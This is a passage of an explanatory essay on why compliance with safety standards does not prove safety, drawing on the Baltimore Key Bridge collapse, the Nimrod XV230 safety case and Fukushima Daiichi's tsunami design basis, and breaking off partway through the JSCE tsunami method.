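# Standards compliance mistaken for demonstrated safety

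## How does following a standard differ from showing that a system is safe?

A safety standard is a published set of requirements for designing, building, running or maintaining a system, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a bridge. Governments, professional associations and industry committees write standards, and much of their content comes from earlier accidents. Compliance means meeting the requirements of a standard, a law or a written commitment. But to show that a system is safe, someone has to find out what could go wrong with that particular system in the place where it will operate, and then give good reasons for believing that serious harm is unlikely enough to accept.

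Following a standard overlaps with showing that a system is safe, and a good standard makes the safety analysis easier. But an organisation can comply without ever doing that analysis. It may then hold every certificate it needs and still run a system that kills people. Engineers and accident investigators have worried for decades about compliance replacing analysis in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil. The same problem now concerns the companies that build advanced AI systems and the governments that regulate them.

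### The terms, applied to one bridge

On 26 March 2024, the 984-foot container ship *Dali* lost electrical power on its way out of Baltimore harbour and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The main spans fell into the river, and six highway workers on the bridge died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave its full account in *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). Soon after the collapse, Maryland governor Wes Moore said that the bridge was fully "up to code", the local news outlet The Banner reported. He seems to have been right under the rules that applied to the bridge.

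A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for new staff at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives water on a staircase as one example. It defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity of that harm. At the Key Bridge, the hazard was heavy ships passing close to piers that could not withstand a collision with them. Pier 17, which the *Dali* hit, stood only 200 feet from the edge of the shipping channel.

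Hazard analysis means finding such conditions, judging how likely and how severe their effects are, and deciding what to do about them. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes it as an attempt to think of every failure and every unforeseen circumstance that could keep a system from meeting its critical requirements. In 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes design standards for American bridges, published a method for calculating how often per year ship collisions would cause a given bridge to collapse. Since 1994 federal rules have required the designers of new bridges to minimise that risk. For existing bridges, AASHTO recommended the calculation in 1991 and again in 2009, but did not require it. The Key Bridge opened in 1977, and its owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, never did the calculation. The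 NTSB (2025) reported in March 2025 that the risk had been almost 30 times the threshold that AASHTO accepts for critical bridges.

AASHTO's 1969 specification was in force when engineers designed the bridge, and compliance meant meeting its requirements. Certification adds a formal statement, by an authority or an approved body, that somebody has met the requirements. ClassNK, a non-governmental society that surveys ships, issued the *Dali*'s certificates on behalf of Singapore, whose flag the ship flew. One certificate concerned the International Safety Management Code, the shipping industry's standard for managing safety. An audit is a check of an organisation's records and practice against stated requirements. The code obliges companies to audit their ships at least once every 12 months, and Synergy, which operated the *Dali*, sent inspectors aboard twice a year with a checklist.

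The design basis is the set of conditions that engineers build a structure or plant to withstand. For example, the piers of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida are surrounded by dolphins, thick cylinders in the water that stop or deflect stray ships. The designers sized the largest dolphins to withstand a hit at 10 knots from a loaded bulk carrier of 23,000 deadweight tons or an empty one of 87,300, and promised nothing about heavier or faster ships.

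Process evidence is about how people built or managed a system: a signed work order, the minutes of a design review, a training record. Product evidence is about the system itself. For example, the Federal Highway Administration calculated for the investigators, after the collision, that Pier 17 could bear a sideways force of about 5.5 million pounds and that the *Dali* had struck it with more than four times as much. Product evidence can also concern the wrong property. If a rating covers only condition, an inspector can truthfully give the top rating to a fender far too weak for the ships passing it. Inspectors in 2021 and 2023 rated the protection around the piers as in place and functioning properly. ArcaMax's *US-required bridge inspections don't test for ship strike* pointed out that the 2021 rating described the protection's condition, not its strength.

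The UK's Military Aviation Authority, in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A safety case for the Key Bridge would have needed a claim such as "a ship that loses power in the channel will not bring down the main spans", and its writer would have had to look for evidence to support that claim. However, the writer of a safety case may not search thoroughly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias and treating the safety case as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. Charles Haddon-Cave,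 who led the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, complained of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper".

Nobody can remove all risk from a bridge that ships pass under, so somebody has to decide how much reduction is enough. The British legal test is that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It rests on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, and is deliberately weighted towards safety. An operator must adopt a measure that reduces risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit is worth. In two extreme examples from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people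 is obviously proportionate.

Maryland has no such test, but the same reasoning applies. The owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge chose to build eight new dolphins for about $90 million to $100 million. A new Key Bridge will cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion. The NTSB warns against applying one bridge's costs to another, and the comparison is easy to make in hindsight. Before the collapse, whether protection was worth the cost would have depended on how likely a ship was to hit the bridge in any one year, which only a hazard analysis could have estimated.

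ALARP belongs to goal-based regulation, which sets the outcome and leaves the operator to show how to reach it. A prescriptive rule sets the measure itself. For example, American bridge inspectors must examine certain critical steel members from within arm's length at least every 24 months. British safety law before 1974 consisted largely of such rules, each for one industry or technology and most written after accidents. According to the Military Aviation Authority, regulators could not keep them up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set general goals instead. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a similar shift across Europe, from complying with codes to requiring developers and operators to make their own safety arguments. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because HSE's inspectors settle most ALARP questions by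 asking whether the operator follows recognised good practice. An operator who wants to do something else must show that it works at least as well. For new technology, where good practice may not exist yet, HSE expects the operator to follow whatever practice does apply and then reason from first principles about what more to do.

### The argument from compliance

People who treat compliance as proof of safety seldom spell out their reasoning. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on standards for critical software, observe that the usual argument is an implicit one: the software is fit for use because it conforms to a standard. Written out in full, with the missing premises supplied, the argument from compliance looks like this:

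- The standard covers every serious hazard of this system, so that anyone who meets its requirements keeps each of those hazards acceptably small.
- The assumptions behind the standard still hold.
- The records of compliance match what people did.
- Therefore the system is safe.

If all the premises are true, the conclusion follows. But a compliance file consists mostly of records, which cannot establish that the standard covers this system's hazards or that its assumptions still hold. Graydon and Holloway argue that conformance to a standard can never entail that a system is safe, unless the safety claim was trivial to begin with. Any of the premises can be false even when the paperwork is in order, and at Baltimore all of them were in doubt.

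The 1969 bridge specification didn't mention ships hitting bridges. The Key Bridge's engineers considered the risk anyway and gave the main piers four dolphins and a set of crushable concrete and timber fenders, but nothing required anyone to check later whether these were strong enough. FreightWaves' *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse* reports that when the NTSB criticised the state for not checking, Governor Moore answered that the bridge had passed every federal safety assessment for 30 years and blamed the ship's operator for gross negligence. The NTSB gave the blackout on the ship as the probable cause of the accident. It also found that the lack of protective measures, which a vulnerability assessment could have prompted, contributed to the collapse and the deaths. The governor's defence is consistent with this finding, because the federal assessments did not include a vulnerability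 assessment. The NTSB identified 68 other bridges, in 19 states, that also lacked a current one.

Sometimes the gap is deliberate. DO-178C, the main guideline for software in civil aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs. As Rushby explains, they cover only whether the specification satisfies the requirements and whether the finished program satisfies the specification. Other guidance covers whether the requirements were right and whether the designers' assumptions describe the real world. A program can therefore meet its specification exactly and still be dangerous. Graydon and Holloway mention car radios that get louder as the car speeds up. The feature needs a data link between the radio and the engine controls, and an attacker might use that link to reach the lights or the brakes.

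Following a standard can even create a hazard. The *Dali*'s main engine shut down automatically whenever its cooling water pressure fell, a setting that an earlier classification society's rules had required. The shutdown protects the engine from overheating, but it also leaves the ship without propulsion, which is dangerous in a narrow channel. On the night of the accident, the engine stopped eight seconds after the lights went out. The crew had six seconds to cancel the shutdown, in the dark, while dozens of other things were failing. The NTSB concluded that the configuration met classification standards when the ship was built, but that it endangered the ship.

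A standard can rest on an outdated assumption. In 1980 a container ship called the *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering about 600 yards from the Key Bridge and ran into Pier 17, the same pier the *Dali* later hit. The fender stopped it, and the pier needed only minor repairs. Engineers rebuilt the ruined fender to its original design criteria, which was sensible for ships of that period, and the collision looked like a successful test. But the *Blue Nagoya* was 390 feet long and weighed about a tenth as much as the *Dali*. Nobody enlarged the fender as ships grew over the next four decades, and the inspections covered changes in the bridge's condition, not in its traffic. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant failed in a comparable way in 2011, when a tsunami exceeded the maximum wave assumed in its design. Graydon and Holloway raise the same possibility for software, where a standard may suit past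 systems better than new ones with more complex processors, more connections or more autonomy.

Inspection records can fail to reflect how a crew actually works. Two diesel generators were supplying the *Dali*'s electricity that night. The ship had proper fuel pumps for them, with backups, which would restart automatically after a blackout. For at least seven months, the crew had instead used a flushing pump, which is meant for clearing fuel out of the pipes during maintenance. It had no backup, and after a loss of power somebody had to go down two decks with a torch and start it by hand. The checklist used by Synergy's inspectors included the proper pumps but not the flushing pump. Their four most recent reports noted no problems with the proper pumps, although the crew had shut them off. Two of those reports included photographs of the flushing pump, without comment. In January 2024, the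 chief engineer at the time wrote in an email, copied to Synergy's technical manager for the vessel, that the proper pumps were out of use. The technical manager who carried out the inspections told investigators that he had not known.

After the first blackout, the flushing pump stayed off, the generators ran short of fuel, and the ship lost power again. The second blackout did not cause the bridge's collapse, since the main engine had already stopped. Nobody appears to have falsified any records, and the ship's safety management certificate, issued in 2022, was based on a system that was supposed to identify this sort of risk. Vague wording in a standard can also let a record be accurate when the work was inadequate. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, requires developers to review each module of code. A team that checks only whether the code is correct,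 not whether anyone else could understand it, can truthfully record that it did the review.

### How much compliance should change a belief

The premises of an argument can still be useful evidence even if the argument can fail. The probative value of a piece of evidence is how far it should change one's belief that a system is safe. Rushby recommends judging it by comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. People find these likelihoods easier to estimate than the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

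Compliance with a standard can be weak evidence that a system is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an inspector starts out 80% confident that a system is safe, because about 80 of every 100 similar systems are. The operator then produces a complete compliance file. Safe systems have such a file 95% of the time, but unsafe ones have it 90% of the time, because the operators of both know how to fill in the forms. So 76 of the 80 safe systems and 18 of the 20 unsafe ones would have a complete file, and the chance that this system is safe is 76 out of 94, or about 81%. The file has raised the inspector's confidence by only about one percentage point.

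Now suppose that a capable team looks for ways the system could kill someone, and the system passes if the team finds none that the operator has not dealt with. Safe systems again pass 95% of the time, but unsafe ones pass only 30% of the time, because the team usually finds the problem. Then 76 safe systems and 6 unsafe ones would pass, so about 93% of the systems that pass would be safe.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Share of safe systems that would have it | Share of unsafe systems that would have it | Belief in safety, starting from 80% |
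|---|---|---|---|
| Complete compliance file | 95% | 90% | about 81% |
| Clean result from a hazard search | 95% | 30% | about 93% |

In symbols, with E for the evidence, the calculation is Bayes' theorem:

P(safe | E) = P(E | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(E | safe) × P(safe) + P(E | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

Safe systems do equally well on both tests, so the tests differ only in how often an unsafe system would pass. One measure that Rushby discusses, due to the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, takes the probability that a safe system passes, subtracts the probability that an unsafe one does, and divides the result by the sum of the two. It gives 0 for evidence that safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to produce and 1 for evidence that an unsafe system could never produce. The file scores about 0.03 and the hazard search 0.52. The tests also differ in what a failure would show. An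 incomplete file would lower the inspector's confidence from 80% to about 67%, whereas a search that found an uncontrolled hazard would lower it to 22%.

Real inspections can be graded the same way, even without numbers. The first blackout on the *Dali* began with a loose wire in the main switchboard. A badly placed label had kept the wire from going fully into its socket. Three days earlier, the crew had completed a six-monthly inspection of that switchboard, which included checking for loose screws and nuts, and had reported nothing abnormal. The NTSB thinks that infrared imaging, which no rule required, might have revealed the bad connection. The crew's inspection would probably have found nothing abnormal whether or not the wire was fully in its socket, so it provided little information about the wire, however carefully they did it. Safety researchers use the term "probative blindness"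 for an organisation's failure to notice that a check provides so little information.

Compliance can still be evidence of safety, though whether it is, and how strong, depends on the case. In the invented example, the file was weak evidence because 90% of unsafe systems could produce one. Had the figure been 40%, the same file would have raised the inspector's confidence to about 90%, nearly as high as the hazard search did. Graydon and Holloway collect several ways a standard might lower that figure. It may make developers more likely to catch the mistakes behind earlier accidents, it may keep out firms that lack the necessary skill, and it gives certifiers grounds to refuse a design they distrust. A standard may also teach good practice to the people who read it, in which case more systems are safe to begin with and the inspector should start with confidence above 80%.

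Civil aviation's record suggests that following software development guidelines can help make systems safer. Rushby wrote in 2017 that investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, as distinct from a flaw in the requirements, but he added that nobody had a good understanding of why the guidelines work. Graydon and Holloway are warier of crediting the guidelines for this record, because careful developers might have produced both the compliance and the safety.

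## How did the Nimrod safety case miss the fire that destroyed the aircraft?

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft, developed from the Comet airliner and in service with the RAF from 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting coalition forces in southern Afghanistan. It took on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker aircraft in mid-air. About 90 seconds later, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They immediately started their emergency drills, sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*, a Harrier pilot reported that the aircraft had exploded six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died.

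The crew could not have put the fire out because it began in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and that had no automatic fire suppression. Eighteen months earlier, the ministry and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that listed a fire started by the hot air duct in that bay as hazard H73. They rated the hazard that later killed the crew "Tolerable" without ever assessing it properly.

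### Where the fuel met the hot duct

An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated first. Its members could not visit the crash site because of fighting nearby, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared, but they had the accident data recorder and part of a tape from the mission equipment. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, then led a two-year inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Both investigations concluded that fuel had escaped into the dry bay and that a duct carrying air at about 400°C had ignited it.

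In the Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave ranks three possible sources of the fuel. He considers an overflow during refuelling the most likely, followed by a leaking pipe coupling and then, much less likely, a coupling damaged by hot air from a failed duct. Which one it was matters little for judging the safety case, because all three put fuel next to the same hot duct.

Three design changes, about ten years apart, had brought the fuel and the duct together. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the cross-feed duct, which carried hot compressed air from a running engine to start another. The duct ran through the bottom of the bay, where leaked fuel could pool, and close to a tangle of fuel pipes with many couplings, according to *A "Normal" Accident*, an engineer's summary of the Review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology. BBC News reported that the first version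 of the Nimrod used the hot air system only to start engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling pack for the electronics of the new MR2 version. The pack ran on air from the duct, so the duct now stayed hot in flight.

The Nimrod first received air-to-air refuelling equipment in 1982, for the Falklands War, and British Aerospace made it a permanent feature in about 1989. A tanker delivers fuel faster and at higher pressure than a ground crew does, which makes leaks and overfilling more likely. An overfull tank released fuel through a relief valve to the outside of the aircraft. On the ground this fuel fell onto the tarmac, but in flight it blew back along the fuselage and some got in through gaps between the panels.

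The duct, the cooling pack and the refuelling equipment each had a sensible purpose, but somebody had to consider all three together to see the full danger. A safety case for the whole aircraft was an obvious place to do that.

### The safety case, step by step

In September 2002 the ministry made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case, already under way, ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did Phases 1 and 2 of the work. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry group responsible for the aircraft in service, did Phase 3. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

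The project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case, with too little supervision. It also left out the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

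Their absence may have mattered a great deal for H73. An anonymous post in *Nimrod Information*, a thread on a pilots' forum, claims that the person who drafted the safety case noticed the hazard but believed the pipes were cold in flight. The post offers no evidence for this, but someone working from old design papers could easily have made that mistake, because the belief was largely correct before 1979. Anyone who operated the cooling pack in the air could have corrected it.

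In Phases 1 and 2, BAE Systems was supposed to find and assess the hazards. Haddon-Cave found the work rushed and full of errors. When it ended, 40% of the hazards were marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the percentages cannot be added together. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

An analyst who cannot settle a question about a hazard is right to record it as open, as the reports did. Those entries were also the clearest sign that the analysis was unfinished. A reader could have seen the gap by counting the hazards marked "Open", without knowing anything about ducts or fuel couplings. If the reader had then checked which of those hazards could destroy an aircraft, they would have found H73.

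BAE Systems presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. According to the Review, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech that the customer accepted the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Someone relying on the presentation alone would probably have missed the gap, but the project team had the reports and failed to read them carefully. QinetiQ's representative was poorly briefed. Nobody from either organisation asked a question that would have exposed the problem, such as how many hazards were still open.

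QinetiQ then signed off the work, although no one there had read any of BAE Systems' reports. The signature was therefore no evidence that the analysis was sound, since an adviser who has not read a report will sign a bad one as readily as a good one. Yet a later reader would most naturally have relied on it, because it seemed to show that an outside expert had checked the analysis.

In the third phase, the project team rated the seriousness of each hazard that BAE Systems had left unresolved. It judged H73 "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". FlightGlobal reported that the Board of Inquiry had already criticised the rating of the fuel and hot air hazard in this bay as "overly optimistic". The rating also made the gap harder to see, because a hazard rated tolerable looks like one that somebody has dealt with. To find the gap, a reader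 would have had to ask for the reasons behind the rating and judge them against the aircraft itself.

In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot air duct connected to the cooling pack burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The burst was direct evidence about the equipment that H73 concerned, but the project team still finished the safety case with the hazard rated tolerable.

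Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is a strong claim, because someone would have had to act on the danger as well as identify it, but what the RAF did after the accident makes it more believable. According to a detailed post by an anonymous contributor, "Woodbine", in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the RAF stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air, stopped using the cooling pack, and pressurised the cross-feed duct only to start engines on the ground. These steps restricted what the aircraft could do but required no new design, and the RAF could have taken them in 2005.

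### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a widespread belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe this expect a safety case only to confirm it, so they have little reason to read the reports closely, and they see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the Review's comparison of the work to archaeology, since those preparing the safety case dug up old design data instead of analysing the aircraft afresh.

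Thirty years of flying is real evidence, and better than a stack of forms. But it is weaker than it looks when the accident in question is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has refuelled in the air 1,000 times without a fire. If the true risk of a fire were one in 1,000 each time, the fleet would still have had a good chance of a clean record:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

So more than a third of fleets with this dangerous fault would have had no fire yet. A safety case is supposed to reveal such faults before they cause an accident.

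Part of the record also predated changes to the aircraft and its use. The duct had stayed hot in flight only since about 1979, permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, and the RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s, over Kosovo and then Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft was also wearing out. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, fuel leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000. No one was analysing the trend. Because most leaks did no harm, people came to accept them as normal. Each harmless leak seemed to support the belief that the aircraft was safe, even though it showed that fuel was escaping.

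The belief in the aircraft was one of several assumptions that nobody tested. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) named two more. People assumed that the ministry's safety system worked because it was complex, and that they could relax once the original manufacturer had the job of writing the safety case. The manufacturer knew the design best, but it was also examining its own past decisions, including the fitting of the duct.

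In 1998 an RAF team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness (its fitness to fly safely) warned that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Notes of a meeting about the team's report dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the ministry in these years, describes how the organisation that supported military equipment then had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while going through one reorganisation after another. Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" after a layer of supervision above him disappeared.

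Haddon-Cave accepted that this pressure partly explained why the team's leaders gave the safety case too little attention, but he did not think it excused them. Baber acknowledged at the inquest that the hazard assessment, which could have revealed the fault, contained mistakes, Army Technology reported.

### Twelve shortcomings of military safety cases

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod safety case was an isolated failure. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he listed twelve shortcomings that he found in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases. He gave them as a flat list, but they fall into five groups.

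| What the shortcomings have in common | The shortcomings |
|---|---|
| Few people could use the document | Excessive length; obscure language; left on a shelf once finished |
| Effort did not follow the risk | Equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards; cost out of proportion to the risks |
| The wrong people did the work | Routine outsourcing to consultants; too little input from operators and maintainers |
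| The document described an aircraft that no longer existed | "Archaeology" in decades-old design papers; no account of ageing |
| The authors knew the answer in advance | Written for compliance only; audits of process; arguments that the aircraft is safe in place of a search for what might make it unsafe |

Several of these had commercial causes. Haddon-Cave thought that consultants often wrote at length to justify their invoices and to give the report what he called a "thud factor". Some consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. The length also made it easier to overlook a catastrophic hazard among hundreds of pages about minor ones.

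Old aircraft are a harder problem, because engineers cannot judge a 1969 design without looking through some old papers to learn what its designers intended. But Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when the aircraft was new. They recommended starting from the aircraft's present use and asking which risks still lacked adequate controls. For the Nimrod, this would have meant starting with a leaky aircraft that refuelled in the air over Afghanistan while its duct was hot.

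The ninth item on Haddon-Cave's list was "compliance only", meaning safety cases that existed because a regulation demanded one. They followed the same mechanical format each time, and writing them had become a secretarial exercise. In some consulting firms, secretaries had in fact prepared them. They also tended to conclude that the aircraft was safe, as the customer or designer wanted. If the only aim is to have a safety case, the right headings and a favourable conclusion are enough, and the author gains nothing by finding a serious hazard, which would mean more work, a delay and perhaps an expensive modification. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case", partly to remove the assumption of safety from the title.

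The tenth item concerned audits, which tended to examine how people had produced a safety case rather than whether its contents were right. An auditor might check that a list of hazards exists, that each hazard has a number and a rating, that the meetings took place and that the independent adviser signed. H73 had both a number and a rating after March 2005. To find the mistake, the auditor would have had to ask why a duct hot enough to ignite fuel was tolerable beside leaking fuel pipes, which takes more time and engineering knowledge. A process audit is cheaper and easier to defend, because two auditors will usually agree on whether a signature is present.

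These habits also occur outside the armed forces. Pennington chaired the public inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales that made 157 people ill and killed one. He saw the same faults in the hazard plan of the butcher responsible. The plan described meat cooling at a physically impossible speed. It did not cover bought-in products, and mistakes in handling them caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the butcher did not notice these faults.

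Haddon-Cave compiled the list after a disaster, so it cannot show how often an overlong or outsourced safety case misses something serious. A long, dull safety case that contained a thorough analysis would have given him little to investigate. The last group in the table is a problem regardless of that frequency. If the authors would have declared the aircraft safe whatever its condition, their conclusion is no evidence of its safety.

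### Was Nimrod a failure to comply?

Haddon-Cave's findings on Nimrod include a series of broken rules. The project team did not follow its own Safety Management Plan and did not properly appoint the independent safety adviser who was meant to audit the safety case. QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant regulations and standards. If everyone had followed the rules, at least one independent person would have read the reports. Yet people usually cite Nimrod as a case of too much compliance and too little thought. Haddon-Cave encouraged this reading when he warned in his 2013 speech of a "false comfort" in complying with long-winded regulations.

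Critics go further and argue that the aircraft had never complied with the rules. In May 2008 the coroner at the inquest, Andrew Walker, found that the Nimrod had never been airworthy (Lawless, 2008, *Coroner says Royal Air Force Nimrod planes have never been airworthy*). According to a press report quoted by the forum member Len Ganley, Tom McMichael, head of airworthiness at BAE Systems, accepted that if the evidence was correct, the aircraft had been unairworthy for 37 years.

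The anonymous contributor "Woodbine" gives the most detailed version of the argument. The ministry's design standard, AvP 970, later reissued as Def Stan 00-970, set requirements for how hot air and fuel systems could interact. By Woodbine's account, the Nimrod breached them when Hawker Siddeley ran the duct close to the fuel pipes, and nobody corrected it during the MR2 conversion or the safety case, though both were opportunities to notice the problem. Woodbine admits that the original clearance records are incomplete. Either nobody recognised the problem in the 1960s, or the ministry recognised it and accepted an exception. If the ministry accepted an exception, the aircraft might have complied on paper while carrying the same risk.

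Another critic dates the management failures earlier than Haddon-Cave did. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, traces them to a policy that the RAF adopted in 1987 and issued in January 1988, and blames that policy for running down the ministry's system for keeping aircraft airworthy. The critic argues that the regulations already required a continuously maintained safety case, so Baber should have inherited one, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning one at all. The page refers to many audits and reports in support, but the document it attaches is the 1998 airworthiness review, from the year in which Haddon-Cave's account of the decline begins.

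The coroner, Walker, had recommended grounding the fleet until certain repairs were complete. A forum member who attended the inquest reported that the project team's new head had described the Nimrod as "tolerably safe but not ALARP". Haddon-Cave rejected some of what Walker said, and replied that he had misunderstood the ALARP test. They disagreed about whether the fleet could keep flying in 2008, after the RAF had stopped using the dangerous equipment in flight. Their dispute does not settle whether the original design met its standard, and Haddon-Cave himself counted the duct among the design flaws that led to the loss.

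The objection is therefore largely right about the facts, but it does less to weaken the idea that compliance had replaced analysis, because the organisations had most of the records that compliance would have produced. The safety case required by the regulations existed, QinetiQ's signature was on file, and H73 had a rating, so an official who checked for these items could have recorded that the requirements were met. The argument from compliance depends on records matching what people did. At QinetiQ they did not match, and the signature hid both a broken rule and an unexamined hazard.

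Following the procedures might not have been enough either. Somebody at QinetiQ could have read every page, found that H73 was open, and agreed that it was tolerable because the fleet had flown for 30 years. In fact, the project team did return to H73 in the third phase and still got it wrong. It is much harder to write a rule that makes experts doubt an aircraft everybody trusts than one that requires them to read and sign a report.

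The critics have a stronger argument about the design standard, because a requirement about hot air ducts near fuel pipes deals with the hazard directly. If "Woodbine" is right about AvP 970, an engineer could have found the danger at any time after 1969 by comparing the dry bay with the standard, without a safety case or much imagination. For this fire, that check might have done more good than four years of work on a safety argument. But according to another post in *Nimrod Information*, the ministry has moved away in recent years from relying on compliance with specific technical requirements.

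## How did Fukushima Daiichi meet its tsunami rules and still flood?

Checking the Nimrod against a specific technical requirement might have revealed the danger in its dry bay. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, did apply a specific technical method, with some care, to estimate how large a tsunami to expect. Its estimate was still less than half the height of the tsunami that hit the plant.

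On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel still produces heat after a shutdown, so pumps have to keep cooling it. Emergency diesel generators started up to power the pumps. About 45 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the seawater pumps, some of the batteries and most of the generators, many of which were in basements. Over the next three days, all three reactors lost their cooling and their fuel melted. More than 300,000 people evacuated, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012).

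### The design height, 1966 to 2011

TEPCO took its first design height from a single tsunami. In 1960 the largest earthquake ever measured, off Chile, sent a wave across the Pacific, and the tide gauge at Onahama port, 50 km south of the future plant, recorded a level of 3.122 metres. (All heights here are above the port's reference level, about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.) The natural ground at the site stood at 30 to 35 metres. TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The main reason was the cost of pumping cooling water uphill, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 study by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA also collected the later estimates:

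| Year | Height | Basis of the figure | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.122 m | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | Obtained its licence |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | New method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) | Raised the seawater pumps or their motors |
| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Disaster plans of two prefectures | Nothing further |
| 2008 | Up to 10.2 m in front of the reactors, 15.7 m at the southern end of the site | JSCE method with an added earthquake off Fukushima | Asked for more research |
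| 2008 | 8.7 to 9.2 m | JSCE method with a model of the earthquake of 869 | Asked for more research |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | JSCE method with newer seabed and tide data | Raised the pumps or motors again |
| 11 March 2011 | 13.1 m at the shore, 15.5 m on the site | The actual tsunami | |

The licence still gave a tsunami height of 3.122 metres on the day of the accident, although by 2002 TEPCO's own estimate was 1.7 metres above the level of the pumps. TEPCO made the later calculations voluntarily and never formally submitted the JSCE results to its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA knew of the results and thought the changes to the pumps were sufficient, but it did not review the calculations. No official had to examine whether the changes would work.

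Underestimating the height of a flood is also more dangerous than underestimating shaking. At Unit 2, the earthquake produced a sideways acceleration about a quarter above the design value TEPCO had adopted in 2008, yet the IAEA found that the shaking had not seriously affected the plant's safety, because Japanese engineers build large margins into their structures. But water that rises slightly above the bottom of a doorway can fill a basement and disable everything in it.

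### How the JSCE method worked

A JSCE subcommittee published the method in February 2002. Its members included academic experts and researchers from TEPCO and other power companies. An engineer using the method goes through four steps:

1. Choose the past tsunami that had the greatest effect on the site.
2. Model the fault that caused it, adjusting the model until the calculated wave best matches the heights recorded along the coast.
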